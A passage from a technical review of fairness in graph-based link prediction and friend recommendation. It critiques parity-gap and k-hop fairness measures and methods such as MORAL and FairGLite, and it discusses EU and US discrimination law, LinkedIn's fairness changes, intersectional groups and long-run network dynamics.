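| Rule | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fairest model above set accuracy and AUC thresholds | 69.2 | 2.6 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 8.2 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6 | 5.6 |

The first two rules give the same accuracy, but the gap under one is three times the gap under the other. NIFTY's original paper used the second rule for NIFTY and the third for its competitor FairGNN. Qian and colleagues propose one rule for all methods, which picks the fairest model among those that reach at least 90% to 95% of the best validation scores. This makes comparisons more equal, but it also favors fairer models even when they lose as much accuracy as the rule allows, so the measured loss depends partly on the rule. In the knowledge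 graph benchmark, the choice of backbone and stopping condition also affected fairness significantly.

Comparing methods at one setting each is also a problem, because most have a parameter that adjusts the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, such as $\delta$ in FairDrop, the number of fairness epochs in FairAdj and the penalty weight in FairWire. In the 2026 comparison, FairWire appears to lose a tenth of its AUC to reduce the gap to zero, but in Kose and Shen's tests on Cora it removed most of the gap and lost only 2.3 points. A fair comparison would vary each method's parameter and plot AUC against the gap to show which method is more accurate at the same gap. Kariotakis and Konar varied FairProp's tolerance and found that accuracy and fairness barely changed until it reached about 0.01, but their main tables still give one result per method.

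The survey *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) recommends reporting how many links a method changed and comparing the method with random changes to the same number of links. The original FairDrop tests included this random comparison. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a method's accuracy comes from its choice of links or just from training on varied graphs.

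### If the test labels are biased

All these measurements of lost accuracy assume that the test labels are right. Critics of the trade-off object that the labels may contain the bias that rewiring is meant to remove. In link prediction, for example, a model's AUC falls when it gives a high score to two people who would get on well but never met. If segregated schools kept them apart, the link may be a good suggestion even though it counts as an error.

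Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group are suitable, but the records wrongly mark ten of the suitable women as unsuitable. A model that copies the records has a measured accuracy of 100% and a parity gap of 10 points. A model that selects exactly the suitable people has no gap, but its measured accuracy is only 95%. Judged by who is actually suitable, the second model is five points more accurate than the first.

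However, a fairness method has no information about which labels are wrong. Another model could close the gap by selecting the 40 women marked as suitable in the records and ten of the other 60 at random. Its measured accuracy would also be 95% and its gap zero. But on average fewer than two of those ten women would be suitable, so its true accuracy would be about 92%, compared with 95% for the model that copied the records. The random selection adds new errors, yet the test results are identical to those of the fair model that corrects the bias.

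The objection is therefore a reason to distrust the measured loss of accuracy, but not to assume that the true loss is zero. It also applies much more to some labels than to others. Loan default records leave out everyone whom lenders refused, and friendships reflect who had the chance to meet. But whether an athlete plays baseball or basketball is a plain fact, so a model that gets it wrong for the sake of parity has become less accurate.

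## Why balancing same-group and cross-group links is not enough

Most studies of link prediction judge a model's fairness by the parity gap for pairs, which is the difference between its predictions for same-group and cross-group pairs. This measure can be misleading because a model can close the gap without suggesting any cross-group contacts to the people who have none.

### What a parity gap of zero allows

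Suppose a predictor gives a score of 1 to the six within-group links in the eight-node graph. It also gives 1 to eight of the nine pairs that join nodes 1, 3 and 4 to nodes 5, 6 and 7 (all except 3-6), and 0 to every other pair. It therefore predicts half of the 12 within-group pairs and half of the 16 cross-group pairs, so the parity gap is zero. The AUC is fairly high, at 0.87. But nodes 2 and 8, the only nodes without a link to the other group, get no cross-group suggestions.

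Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026) argue in *k-hop Fairness* that trained models will tend towards such solutions. They reason that a model trained for both accuracy and parity will favour the most likely cross-group links, and in a homophilic network those are where the groups already mix. This is plausible, and FairAdj's loss allowed something similar in the equal-means example. But the paper illustrates this with a drawing of a small network and doesn't count who receives a real model's suggestions.

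The parity gap also stays the same if the two groups are swapped, so it doesn't show which one is worse off. Suppose A and B have four members each, every pair within A scores 0.8, every pair within B scores 0.2 and every cross-group pair scores 0.5. Each group has six pairs, so the within-group average is 0.5 and the gap is zero. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a member of A can expect 4.4 links and a member of B 2.6.

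### Exposure at a fixed distance

Marey, Viard and Laclau propose measuring fairness separately at each distance, where distance is the number of steps on the shortest path between two people. LinkedIn already sorts its suggestions this way. Let $N^{(k)}(v)$ be the people exactly $k$ steps from $v$, and $h(v,u)$ the predicted probability of a link. The exposure of $v$ to group $s$ at distance $k$ is

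$$f_s^{(k)}(v) = \frac{1}{|N^{(k)}(v)|}\sum_{u \in N^{(k)}(v),\; S(u) = s} h(v,u)$$

Averaging this over the members of group $a$ who have anyone at that distance gives the group's exposure, $\phi_{a \to s}^{(k)}$. The $k$-hop fairness gap is the largest difference between two groups' exposure to the same group:

$$NF^{(k)} = \max_s \max_{a \neq b}\left|\phi_{a \to s}^{(k)} - \phi_{b \to s}^{(k)}\right|$$

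Replacing $h$ with 1 makes exposure the share of group $s$ among the people at distance $k$. The same formula then measures the $k$-hop structural bias of the network itself, $NB^{(k)}$.

Everyone counts equally in these averages, whereas assortativity gives more weight to people with many ties. With two groups, one-step structural bias equals the absolute value of assortativity if all members of a group have the same mix of friends. In the eight-node graph they don't, and the two measures differ:

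| Network | Assortativity | Bias at 1 step | At 2 steps | At 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 3-6 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 1-8 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Add 2-8 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 |

Each addition is one cross-group link, so each lowers assortativity by the same amount. One-step bias falls least with 3-6, which joins two people who already have friends in the other group, and most with 2-8, which gives two people their first friend in the other group. The paper's appendix gives a starker example of three tree-shaped networks that have identical counts of each kind of link and assortativity near zero. As the trees grow, their one-step biases approach 0, 1/2 and 1/4.

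### Taking the parity gap apart

Marey, Viard and Laclau also show that, for two groups, the parity gap is a sum over people and distances:

$$\Delta_{DP}^{link} = \left|\sum_k \sum_v \omega^{(k)}(v)\left(\frac{f_{same}^{(k)}(v)}{P(S = S')} - \frac{f_{diff}^{(k)}(v)}{P(S \neq S')}\right)\right|$$

Here $f_{same}$ and $f_{diff}$ are $v$'s exposure to its own group and to the other group. The weight $\omega^{(k)}(v)$ is the chance that a randomly drawn pair starts at $v$ and is $k$ steps apart. The probabilities in the denominators are the chances that a random pair does or doesn't share the attribute.

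The parity gap can be zero because positive and negative terms cancel. For the predictor with no parity gap and an AUC of 0.87, pairs one step apart contribute +0.31, which equals the whole divide in the recorded network. Pairs two steps apart contribute −0.25, and pairs three steps apart contribute −0.06. Well-connected people also dominate the sum. For example, at one step, node 1 has four times the weight of node 2.

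### Where the new measure misleads

The $k$-hop gap can also be misleading. If a model gives every pair the same score $c$, then $NF^{(k)} = c \cdot NB^{(k)}$. The model therefore looks unfair wherever the network is divided, even though it treats every pair identically, and it looks fairer if it lowers all its scores. Marey, Viard and Laclau found that the distances with the most structural bias usually had the largest fairness gaps, and took this as support for the measure. Some of that match follows from the formula alone. On Citeseer, three fairness-aware methods with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.52 had the same gaps as one another at each of the six distances, from 0.30 at one step down to 0.10 at six, as they would if they gave nearly every pair the same score.

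This also weakens one of the paper's most striking contrasts. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs with left or right as the sensitive attribute, EDITS had a parity gap of only 0.06 but a one-step gap of 0.77. This could reflect hidden segregation, but scores close to 1 for every pair would produce roughly the same result, because the network's assortativity is about 0.8.

More seriously, the formula discards the direction of the difference. In the eight-node graph, everyone's friends come mostly from their own group, while everyone three steps away belongs to the other group. Both count as bias. Adding the link 1-8 improves access by bringing node 8 within two steps of nodes 2, 3 and 4, but this raises the two-step bias from 0 to 0.19.

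As a result, the measure can penalise the distant introductions it was meant to encourage. A predictor that gives every pair in the eight-node graph a score of 0.5 has a parity gap of zero and a three-step gap of 0.5. Setting the scores of the seven pairs at three steps to zero closes the three-step gap, but removes seven cross-group suggestions and opens a parity gap of 0.22. With two groups, the structural bias also stays the same if the groups swap places, so it doesn't show which one is disadvantaged. The separate exposures $\phi_{a \to s}^{(k)}$ avoid both problems and are more useful to publish than the gap.

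### Reducing bias at one distance

Marey, Viard and Laclau added links to several networks to see how reducing bias at one distance affects bias at others. At each step, they computed the gradient of $NB^{(k)}$ for one chosen distance, added the missing link with the largest predicted reduction, and recorded the bias at the other distances. On Polblogs, reducing two-step bias also reduced one-step bias but raised three-step bias. Other networks had different patterns, so reducing bias at one distance doesn't necessarily reduce it at the next.

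They summarised these effects with correlations between the bias curves, all significant at the 1% level. Two curves that both drift steadily will nearly always correlate, so the significance tests add little evidence. The correlations also show the direction of the side effect but not its size, since a strong correlation can accompany a tiny change.

Their second method leaves the network alone and edits a trained model's scores. It adjusts only pairs exactly $k$ steps apart, to minimise $NF^{(k)}$ plus a penalty on the size of the adjustments. The results for a GCN on Polblogs were:

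| Pairs edited | 1-step gap | 2-step gap | 4-step gap | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 1 step apart | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 2 steps apart | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 4 steps apart | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The first edit changes only the scores of pairs already linked in the training graph. Platforms don't suggest friends a user already has, so this improvement would never change the recommendations users see, even though the edit appears to have no drawback.

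Recommenders find most of their suggestions among friends of friends, who are two steps away. At that distance, the edit made the model nearly useless. It also widened the equal opportunity gap from 0.09 to 0.40. The damage was much smaller with node2vec on an extract from Pokec, where the two-step gap fell from 0.26 to 0.06 and AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.77.

Editing pairs four steps apart barely reduced accuracy but increased the parity gap. The effect was stronger on an artificial network with three groups, where the four-step gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01 while the parity gap rose from 0.30 to 0.48. This is most likely because, as in the eight-node graph, distant pairs are mostly cross-group, and lowering their scores evens out exposure at that distance.

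### A taxonomy of structural biases

The same three researchers, now with Mathilde Perez, asked in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* how much of a model's unfairness comes from homophily at all. Marey and colleagues collected 14 measures of structural bias. Ten describe individuals and compare the groups' averages:

$$\omega_M = \frac{E[M \mid S=0] - E[M \mid S=1]}{E[M]}$$

$M$ can be, for example, a person's number of ties, their closeness to everyone else, or the diversity of their friends. The sign of this measure shows which group is ahead. When $M$ is the number of ties, men in the computer science mentor network have an advantage of 0.22. The other four measures describe the groups as a whole: assortativity, the average distance between members of different groups, the ratio of the exponents that describe how ties are concentrated among popular members, and information unfairness.

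Real networks with recorded sensitive attributes are too few to separate these measures, so Marey and colleagues built a generator based on preferential attachment. A newcomer links to person $v$ with probability proportional to

$$k_v + (e^\beta - 1)\quad\text{if the two share a group, and to}\quad k_v\quad\text{if not}$$

where $k_v$ is $v$'s number of ties and $\beta$ sets the homophily. Suppose $e^\beta = 3$ and a newcomer from A joins the eight-node graph. Node 2 has a weight of 3 and node 8 a weight of 1, although each has one tie. Node 5, the popular member of B, still outranks node 2 with a weight of 4. Overall the newcomer picks a member of A 65% of the time, compared with 50% at $\beta = 0$.

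The generator has a separate variant fitted to each of the blog, Facebook and co-authorship networks. In the Facebook and co-authorship variants, a newcomer first picks one person and then links mainly to that person's contacts. The fit is good for assortativity (0.81 in the real blog network, 0.82 in the artificial one) but worse for the number of friends, which averages 52 per user in the real Facebook network and 33 in the artificial one.

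For each case, they then varied the group sizes and $\beta$ to generate the 1,024 graphs. On every graph, they trained three standard link predictors to recommend ten new contacts to each person.

### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis was that structure largely determines how fair standard models are. Marey and colleagues trained a random forest, a flexible prediction method, to predict each model's fairness from the 14 measures. It explained between 91% and nearly 100% of the variance in fairness, and assortativity alone accounted for most of that.

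These percentages are less impressive than they seem because, within each case, the graphs differ only in group sizes, $\beta$ and chance. If a forest can infer group sizes and $\beta$ from a set of measures, it will predict fairness well from them, whether or not those measures affect fairness. Real networks differ in many more ways, so the same forest would probably do worse on them.

The second hypothesis was that a fairness method works only if it addresses the bias the network has. The team trained six fairness-aware methods on 256 graphs per case, because the full set would have taken too much computing. Fairness varied far more from graph to graph than accuracy did, and no method did best in every case. On the blog graphs, three methods improved both accuracy and parity: DeBayes (which corrects for each node's number of links), FLIP (which uses an adversary) and MORAL. On the co-authorship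 graphs, only DeBayes gave a real improvement, and FairAdj and MORAL lost accuracy. The team's explanations for these differences are sensible, but they came after the results, and the team did not test them by switching off parts of the methods.

The third was the null hypothesis that other structural biases have no effect on fairness-aware methods once assortativity is held constant. To test it, the team ranked all graphs on each measure, removed what assortativity explained, and correlated what remained. They rejected the hypothesis. Besides neighbourhood diversity and information flow, differences in how concentrated the groups' ties were also correlated with worse parity across methods and cases. For equal opportunity, the correlations changed sign between methods or cases.

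This is good evidence that assortativity isn't enough to predict how a fairness method will perform, but weaker evidence about which other bias matters. Graphs in this collection with the same assortativity differ mainly in relative group size, which also affects several of the measures, so neighbourhood diversity may partly reflect how small the minority is. Marey and colleagues acknowledge that a full causal analysis would need further assumptions. Their generator also handles only two groups and undirected links, which excludes most questions about ethnicity and all networks of one-way follows.

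### Three kinds of link and the order of the list

The parity gap leaves out distance, among other things. Mattos and colleagues object that it pools A–A with B–B links. They also point out that it averages scores, even though users see a ranked list and mostly look at the top.

They therefore use a measure from research on search engines, the normalised discounted KL-divergence:

$$NDKL = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\,D_{KL}(\hat\pi_k \,\Vert\, \pi), \qquad Z = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

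Here $\pi$ is the mix of the three kinds of link (A–A, B–B and A–B) in the real network, and $\hat\pi_k$ is the mix among the first $k$ pairs in the list. $D_{KL}$ is zero when the mixes match and grows as they diverge. The logarithm makes early positions count more.

The eight-node graph has three A–A links, three B–B links and three A–B links. Suppose a model ranks those nine links first and gives them almost identical scores. If all the A–A links come first, then the B–B links, then the A–B links, NDKL is 0.69. If the three kinds alternate, it is 0.33. The parity gap is 0.31 either way. NDKL isn't zero even for alternating, the best possible order, because the first entry has to be of one kind. The first few entries have less effect in longer lists, so NDKL values for lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

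NDKL also treats groups unevenly when one is small. In the credit default data, 86% of links are within the larger age group, 12% are between groups, and 2% are within the smaller group. A list containing only links within the larger group would have an NDKL of just 0.15, even though it leaves out the smaller group. A list containing only links within the smaller group would have an NDKL of 3.9. Mattos and colleagues report that Graphair had a parity gap of 0.00 and an NDKL of 0.67 on this dataset. By the published formula, an NDKL that high means too many links of a rarer kind, quite possibly cross-group ones.

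### MORAL

Their own method, MORAL, works on any link predictor's output:

1. Train a separate link predictor for each kind of link.
2. Sort the candidate pairs of each kind by score.
3. At each position in the final list, look at the best remaining pair of each kind and take the one that brings the list's mix closest to $\pi$.

One reason for separate predictors is that a GNN without distinguishing features gives the same representation to people in matching positions. Nodes 2 and 8 are in such positions, so the pairs 1-2 and 1-8 would get the same score, even though 1-2 is within group A and 1-8 crosses groups.

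Oldenburg and colleagues reran the tests and found that the released code didn't match the paper. It calculated the target mix from people's groups instead of kinds of link, and it calculated the parity gap from the group of only one person in each pair. Correcting the code changed the results for lists of 1,000 pairs as follows. DetConstSort is an older method that reorders a list to keep minimum shares of each kind, and precision is the share of listed pairs that are real links.

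| Method | Facebook, NDKL | Facebook, precision | NBA, NDKL | NBA, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk | 0.06 → 0.02 | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.55 → 0.53 |
| DetConstSort | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.97 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.21 → 0.75 |
| MORAL | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.80 → 0.75 |

MORAL still had the lowest or joint lowest NDKL on all six datasets, but its lead shrank, and the older method now matches its precision. The lead was clearer on a second measure, which adds up how far the attention given to each kind of link departs from the target. On Pokec-z, MORAL scored 0.001, Fairwalk 0.035 and DetConstSort 0.116. Most of the improvement came from reordering, which cut NDKL by 67% compared with the raw output of the separate predictors.

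MORAL and both measures use the existing network's mix of same-group and cross-group links as the target. Oldenburg and colleagues describe this as avoiding amplification of the original bias, not correcting it. If men and women in a network rarely connect, MORAL will rarely suggest links between them. The tests also rank pairs across the whole network. A thousand pairs can involve at most 2,000 of Pokec-z's 67,800 users, so a perfect score doesn't measure what the other users see, and those users could easily include someone in node 2's position.

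### The case for keeping the parity gap

Homophily explains most of the variation in fairness in the synthetic graphs and directly affects the parity gap, so a large gap is a useful warning. Researchers can compute the gap from only scores and group labels, and they can compare new results with old ones because almost every earlier study reports it.

The alternatives are harder to use. Measuring $k$-hop bias exactly requires the distance between every two people. This took at most two seconds on networks of up to 3,264 people, but the computation grows with the square of the network's size, so a large platform would have to estimate exposure from a sample of users. When each model has several distances, it is also easy to publish only the favorable ones. The number of link types also grows quickly with the number of groups. Oldenburg and colleagues split the credit data into ten age groups,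 which gave 55 link types, and found that NDKL rose steadily as they added groups.

Some evidence against the parity gap is also weaker than it looks. In the rerun, the gap stayed near 0.0001 regardless of the number of age groups, but Oldenburg and colleagues computed it only among the top 1,000 pairs, whose scores were probably all close to the maximum. Computing it over all pairs, as is usual, would have been a harder test. It is sensible to keep the parity gap but stop treating zero as the goal.

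### What a fuller audit would report

An audit would start with the network and give each figure by group. For the eight-node graph it would contain:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ties | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Links within the group (3 more cross) | 3 | 3 |
| Other group's share of people 1 step away | 31% | 31% |
| 2 steps away | 50% | 50% |
| 3 steps away | 100% | 100% |
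| Isolation (total effective resistance to others) | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| People with no tie to the other group | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The second half would cover the recommender, leaving out pairs that are already linked. It would give the parity gap, the average score and accuracy for each kind of link at each distance, and the mix of groups in the lists users see. It would also count the users whose list contains nobody from the other group.

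The first half alone changes the diagnosis for this network. Neither group is ahead on any line of the table, although an assortativity of 0.33 suggests a conflict between A and B. Nodes 2 and 8, one from each group, are the people who stand out, and a recommender could reach a parity gap of zero without ever connecting either of them to someone new.

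## Conditions for using rewiring on a real platform

A platform can't delete a link because two people share an ethnicity unless it knows the ethnicity of both. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 30% of users volunteered such information. If 30% of a platform's users disclosed their ethnicity, and friends did so independently of each other, the platform would know the ethnicity of both people for only 9% of its links. For the rest, it would have to guess the missing information, ask users for it or choose a method that doesn't need it.

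### Guessed and wrong attributes

Suppose a platform guesses everyone's group and is wrong about a share $\varepsilon$ of them at random. With two groups of equal size, the measured gaps are

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\Delta_{DP} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\Delta_{DP}^{link}$$

Wrong guesses about group membership shrink the measured gap more for pairs than for individuals, because one wrong guess is enough to make a within-group pair look like a cross-group one. If 20% of guesses are wrong, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6 for individuals and 3.6 for pairs. A small measured gap can therefore be due to poor labels.

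A GNN predicts people's groups partly from their friends, so its errors aren't random, and it tends to be wrong about people with many friends in the other group. In the eight-node graph, node 3 has one friend in each group, so its friends don't indicate which group it belongs to. If the model puts node 3 in group B, the link 3-7 looks like a within-group link. FairDrop at $\delta = \frac14$ then keeps this link a quarter of the time instead of three quarters, although it is node 3's only link to the other group. The mistake only lowers the measured assortativity from 0.33 to 0.30, so it is hard to detect from that number.

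Dai and Wang designed FairGNN in 2020 to handle missing attributes. One GNN estimates the missing attributes from the known ones, and the main model trains against an adversary that uses these estimates. FairGLite, by Wang, Yin and colleagues, also estimates missing attributes, but its fairness penalty gives less weight to people whose estimates are uncertain. In their tests, they hid the attribute for 40% of people in the training and validation data and kept it for everyone in the test data. The table gives parity gaps in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets. FairRF is an older method that never uses the attribute.

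| Dataset | Plain GCN | FairGNN | FairRF | FairGLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 11.7 (78.1) | 12.3 (68.7) | 6.7 (73.5) | 3.5 (74.3) |
| Pokec-z | 7.5 (69.9) | 3.8 (68.9) | 3.2 (69.0) | 3.1 (67.1) |
| Pokec-n | 8.4 (68.9) | 3.6 (67.5) | 5.6 (67.3) | 2.3 (68.9) |
| NBA | 6.3 (66.8) | 3.6 (65.8) | 4.4 (66.4) | 3.2 (72.3) |

FairGNN roughly halved the gap on three datasets, but on the credit data it was less fair and much less accurate than the plain GCN. On Pokec-z, FairRF did about as well as FairGLite without using any attributes. Most differences between the fairness methods are smaller than the variation between runs.

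The tests were also easier than the problem that Wang, Yin and colleagues describe. They argue that members of favoured groups disclose more readily, which skews estimates, but they hid attributes at random. They also left 60% visible, twice the share that they say users volunteer. Weighting by confidence doesn't help when the estimator assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. In the village with a 20% minority and random friendships, friends' groups reveal nothing about a person's own, so an estimator that relied on them would put everyone, including the whole minority, in the majority with 80% confidence.

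Guessing sensitive attributes also raises a privacy problem. *FairGE* (2026) objects that estimators like FairGNN's can reconstruct what people deliberately withheld, and its own method avoids this reconstruction. *Grad2Fair* (2026) also aims at fairness without demographic data. *FairGU* (2026), a method for removing people's data from a trained model, nevertheless estimates a sensitive attribute for every node. It defends this as privacy-preserving partly because the estimator generates no synthetic data. That defence is weak, because a correct guess about someone's religion exposes their religion regardless of how the model made the guess.

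Even a method that trains without attribute data needs some to check the result, but checking takes far less than rewiring the whole graph. With 5,000 volunteers from each of two groups, the margin of error on a parity gap is about two percentage points. A platform could therefore audit a recommender even if it has too little attribute data for rewiring, as long as the volunteers are representative of its users.

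### What European law allows

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the change took effect. Article 4a covers special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health. Gender and age are not among them, so ordinary data protection rules apply to those.

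Under Article 4a, providers of high-risk AI systems may exceptionally process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A second paragraph extends the permission to other AI systems, which would normally include a friend recommender. There the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The paragraph stresses cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", a fair description of a recommender that retrains on friendships it suggested. It creates no duty to look for bias. In both cases the company must meet six conditions:

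- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
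- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

These conditions suit an occasional audit better than permanent rewiring. FairDrop needs the attribute at every retraining and FairProp at every prediction. Article 4a doesn't specify when a company has "corrected" a bias that returns as users form new friendships each week. The first condition also becomes harder to meet as methods that don't use the attribute improve. Guessing the attribute doesn't avoid the rules, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 (case C-184/20) that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information also count as special categories.

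The Commission proposed setting the threshold at necessity, but the Council and Parliament raised it to strict necessity (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the stricter test in January, according to National Law Review. The Digital Omnibus also postpones the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment to 2 December 2027, and makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems embedded in very large online platforms. The privacy rules may change again, because a linked proposal would amend several data protection laws, according to the European disability organisation EDF (2026).

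### Different treatment as a legal risk

A platform that is allowed to process data on people's ethnicity may still be prohibited from treating them differently because of it. If it leaves a gap between groups uncorrected, it risks a claim of indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule harms one group. If it corrects scores by group, it risks a claim of direct discrimination. The EU's Racial Equality Directive prohibits both kinds of discrimination in employment and services, and its exception for positive action is addressed to member states, not to companies.

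American law has the same tension. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, covers both kinds of claim, but it also forbids adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race or sex when selecting or referring candidates. It is debatable whether a recommender's score counts as such a test. Ordinary friend suggestions mostly fall outside the law, but a tool that refers candidates to recruiters is much closer to being covered.

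State law is still changing. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, as LawFuel reported in *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). xAI had sued over the old law in April. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as focused more on the outcomes of AI systems than on the technology. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that enforcement was suspended in October and that a hearing on detailed rules was due that month.

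Federal policy pushes in the opposite direction. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported a July proposal that singles out Colorado's already repealed ban. Civil rights advocates quickly warned that such policies could stop states from regulating discriminatory AI (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).

The legal risk probably depends on where a method uses the attribute. FairProp shifts each person's representation by group, so two people who differ only in ethnicity can get different predictions. FairDrop uses the attribute only to choose training links, so it is harder to show that any one person was treated differently. The safest course is to select people by their position in the network, for example by suggesting contacts to the most isolated users, whatever their group. In the Google+ sample, where women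 were on average almost twice as isolated as men, this rule would probably help women most.

### The value of in-group ties

All of this assumes that cross-group links benefit the people who get them. ICLR Blog Track disputes this for marginalised communities, such as LGBTQIA+, Black and Indigenous users, many of whom rely on safe spaces online. A recommender that introduces hostile users to them can cause severe psychological harm and violate their privacy. Many of these people also feel isolated offline and go online to find others who share their identity, while dyadic fairness rewards links between people of different groups.

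Parity affects a small group far more than a large one. If suggestions ignore the attribute, a member of a 5% minority sees on average one person from their own group in a list of 20, while a majority member sees 19. Minority members keep their existing friendships but get fewer in-group suggestions. If 2% of the majority are hostile to the minority, a list with 19 majority members includes at least one hostile person about a third of the time.

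The other side has better data, from the LinkedIn experiments on weak ties and Chetty and colleagues' work on friendships across class lines. But neither study measured hostility, and the blog post includes no measurements. Both sides could be right, since a contact at another company and a friend who has also just come out meet different needs.

A platform can avoid some of the conflict by sharing information without suggesting new ties. For example, it can show Sophia the job ad without introducing her to David. Referrals and advice do require a relationship, and cross-group suggestions for those purposes are easier to justify on a professional network than on a support forum.

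A platform could decide whether to use rewiring by running a randomised experiment that varies the share of cross-group suggestions. The experiment would have to record job outcomes, harms (blocks, reports and people leaving) and whether minority members still find each other. Serious harm is rare, so the experiment has to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in harassment from one to two users per thousand requires about 23,500 minority members in each arm. If reports rise and job outcomes don't improve, the platform should stop rewiring. If reports rise and job outcomes do improve, averages can't show whether the benefit justifies the harm, and it is better to let users choose whom they want to meet.

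### What LinkedIn changed

LinkedIn has published some results of this kind. The first three rows below come from VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*, and the last comes from *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023).

| System | Change | Groups compared | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People You May Know | Ranked people with many unanswered invitations lower | None | Invitations sent −1%, visits by recipients +1% |
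| People You May Know | Gave qualified frequent and infrequent visitors equal representation | Frequency of visits | Invitations to infrequent visitors +5.44%, connections +4.8% |
| Matching of job candidates | Reranked to a representative gender mix | Gender | None given |
| People Also Viewed | Recalibrated scores after the model ran | Gender | Gap cut from 13.3% to 0 on stored data; actions on profiles +2% in a live test |

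In all four cases, LinkedIn changed scores or rankings and left the graph unchanged. That is understandable, since a company can test a new ranking on some of its users and withdraw it the same day. But reranking can't help someone who never becomes a candidate. A recommender that considers only friends of friends will not suggest node 8 to node 2, however it ranks the candidates.

The connection results are encouraging, but they compare frequent and infrequent visitors, so they provide little evidence about gender or ethnicity. LinkedIn told VentureBeat that it looked forward to measuring fairness by age, race and gender too. The gender result for People Also Viewed is limited because recalibration only makes a given score mean the same chance of a response for women and men. If members respond to 10% of men's profiles and 5% of women's, perfectly calibrated scores will still favour men.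 In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) address this by separating the algorithm's bias from its users' bias. Saint-Jacques also told Fortune (2020) that treating people the same way does not necessarily make outcomes equal.

In the People Also Viewed test, LinkedIn also measured how often people accepted invitations and how often they reported other members, which is relevant to the worry about hostility. LinkedIn collects self-reported attributes through a feature called Self-ID rather than using noisy ones to correct scores. This avoids the errors described above, but the correction then depends on who chooses to answer.

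LinkedIn made these measurements itself. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) argues for independent audits of the company's recruiting search, because a bias of a few percent can affect thousands of careers. But outside auditors, like the platform, have to guess the candidates' demographics.

### People who belong to several groups

Balancing one attribute at a time can leave large gaps between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a recommender shows a job ad to 60% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of black men and 60% of black women, and the four groups are the same size. The parity gap is zero for both gender and race, yet white women and black men see the ad a third less often than the other two groups.

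Rewiring is also difficult because a link between a white woman and a black woman is within-group by gender and cross-group by race. FairDrop at $\delta = \frac14$ would keep the link 25% of the time if it balanced gender and 75% of the time if it balanced race. Defining a group for every combination of attributes removes the ambiguity but creates many more groups. Two genders, five ethnicities and four age bands give 40 groups and 820 kinds of pair.

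Most of those groups would be too small to study. In a sample of 10,000 users, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about 100 members, and at a 30% disclosure rate only about 30 of them share their attributes. ICLR Blog Track adds that some people are so marginalised, in several ways at once, that they never appear in the data. A platform can at least publish the uncertainty for small groups instead of merging them into larger ones that look fair.

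### Networks that keep changing

An edit is based on the network as it was when the edit was made. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, written partly at LinkedIn, simulated what happens later. The simulation covered a network of 1,000 members, 35% of them in a minority group, and ran for 2,500 steps with lists of 20 suggestions. Majority members started with about 30% more connections on average than minority members, and without intervention the gap grew to 60%.

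The researchers then made the recommender show both groups at equal rates. The majority's share of exposure fell from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the population, and minority members ended up with about two more connections on average than without the intervention. The gap in connections still grew, but more slowly, even though a snapshot of the lists at any point would have looked fair. Majority members had larger networks, so they asked for suggestions more often, and more of their suggestions led to a connection.

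A variant of Avin and colleagues' model in the same paper gives the long-run result exactly. Equal exposure means that a suggestion comes from the minority with probability $r$, the minority's share of the population. A newcomer accepts someone from the same group with probability $p_0$ in the majority and $p_1$ in the minority, and someone from the other group with probability $1-p_0$ or $1-p_1$. The minority's share of link ends then settles at

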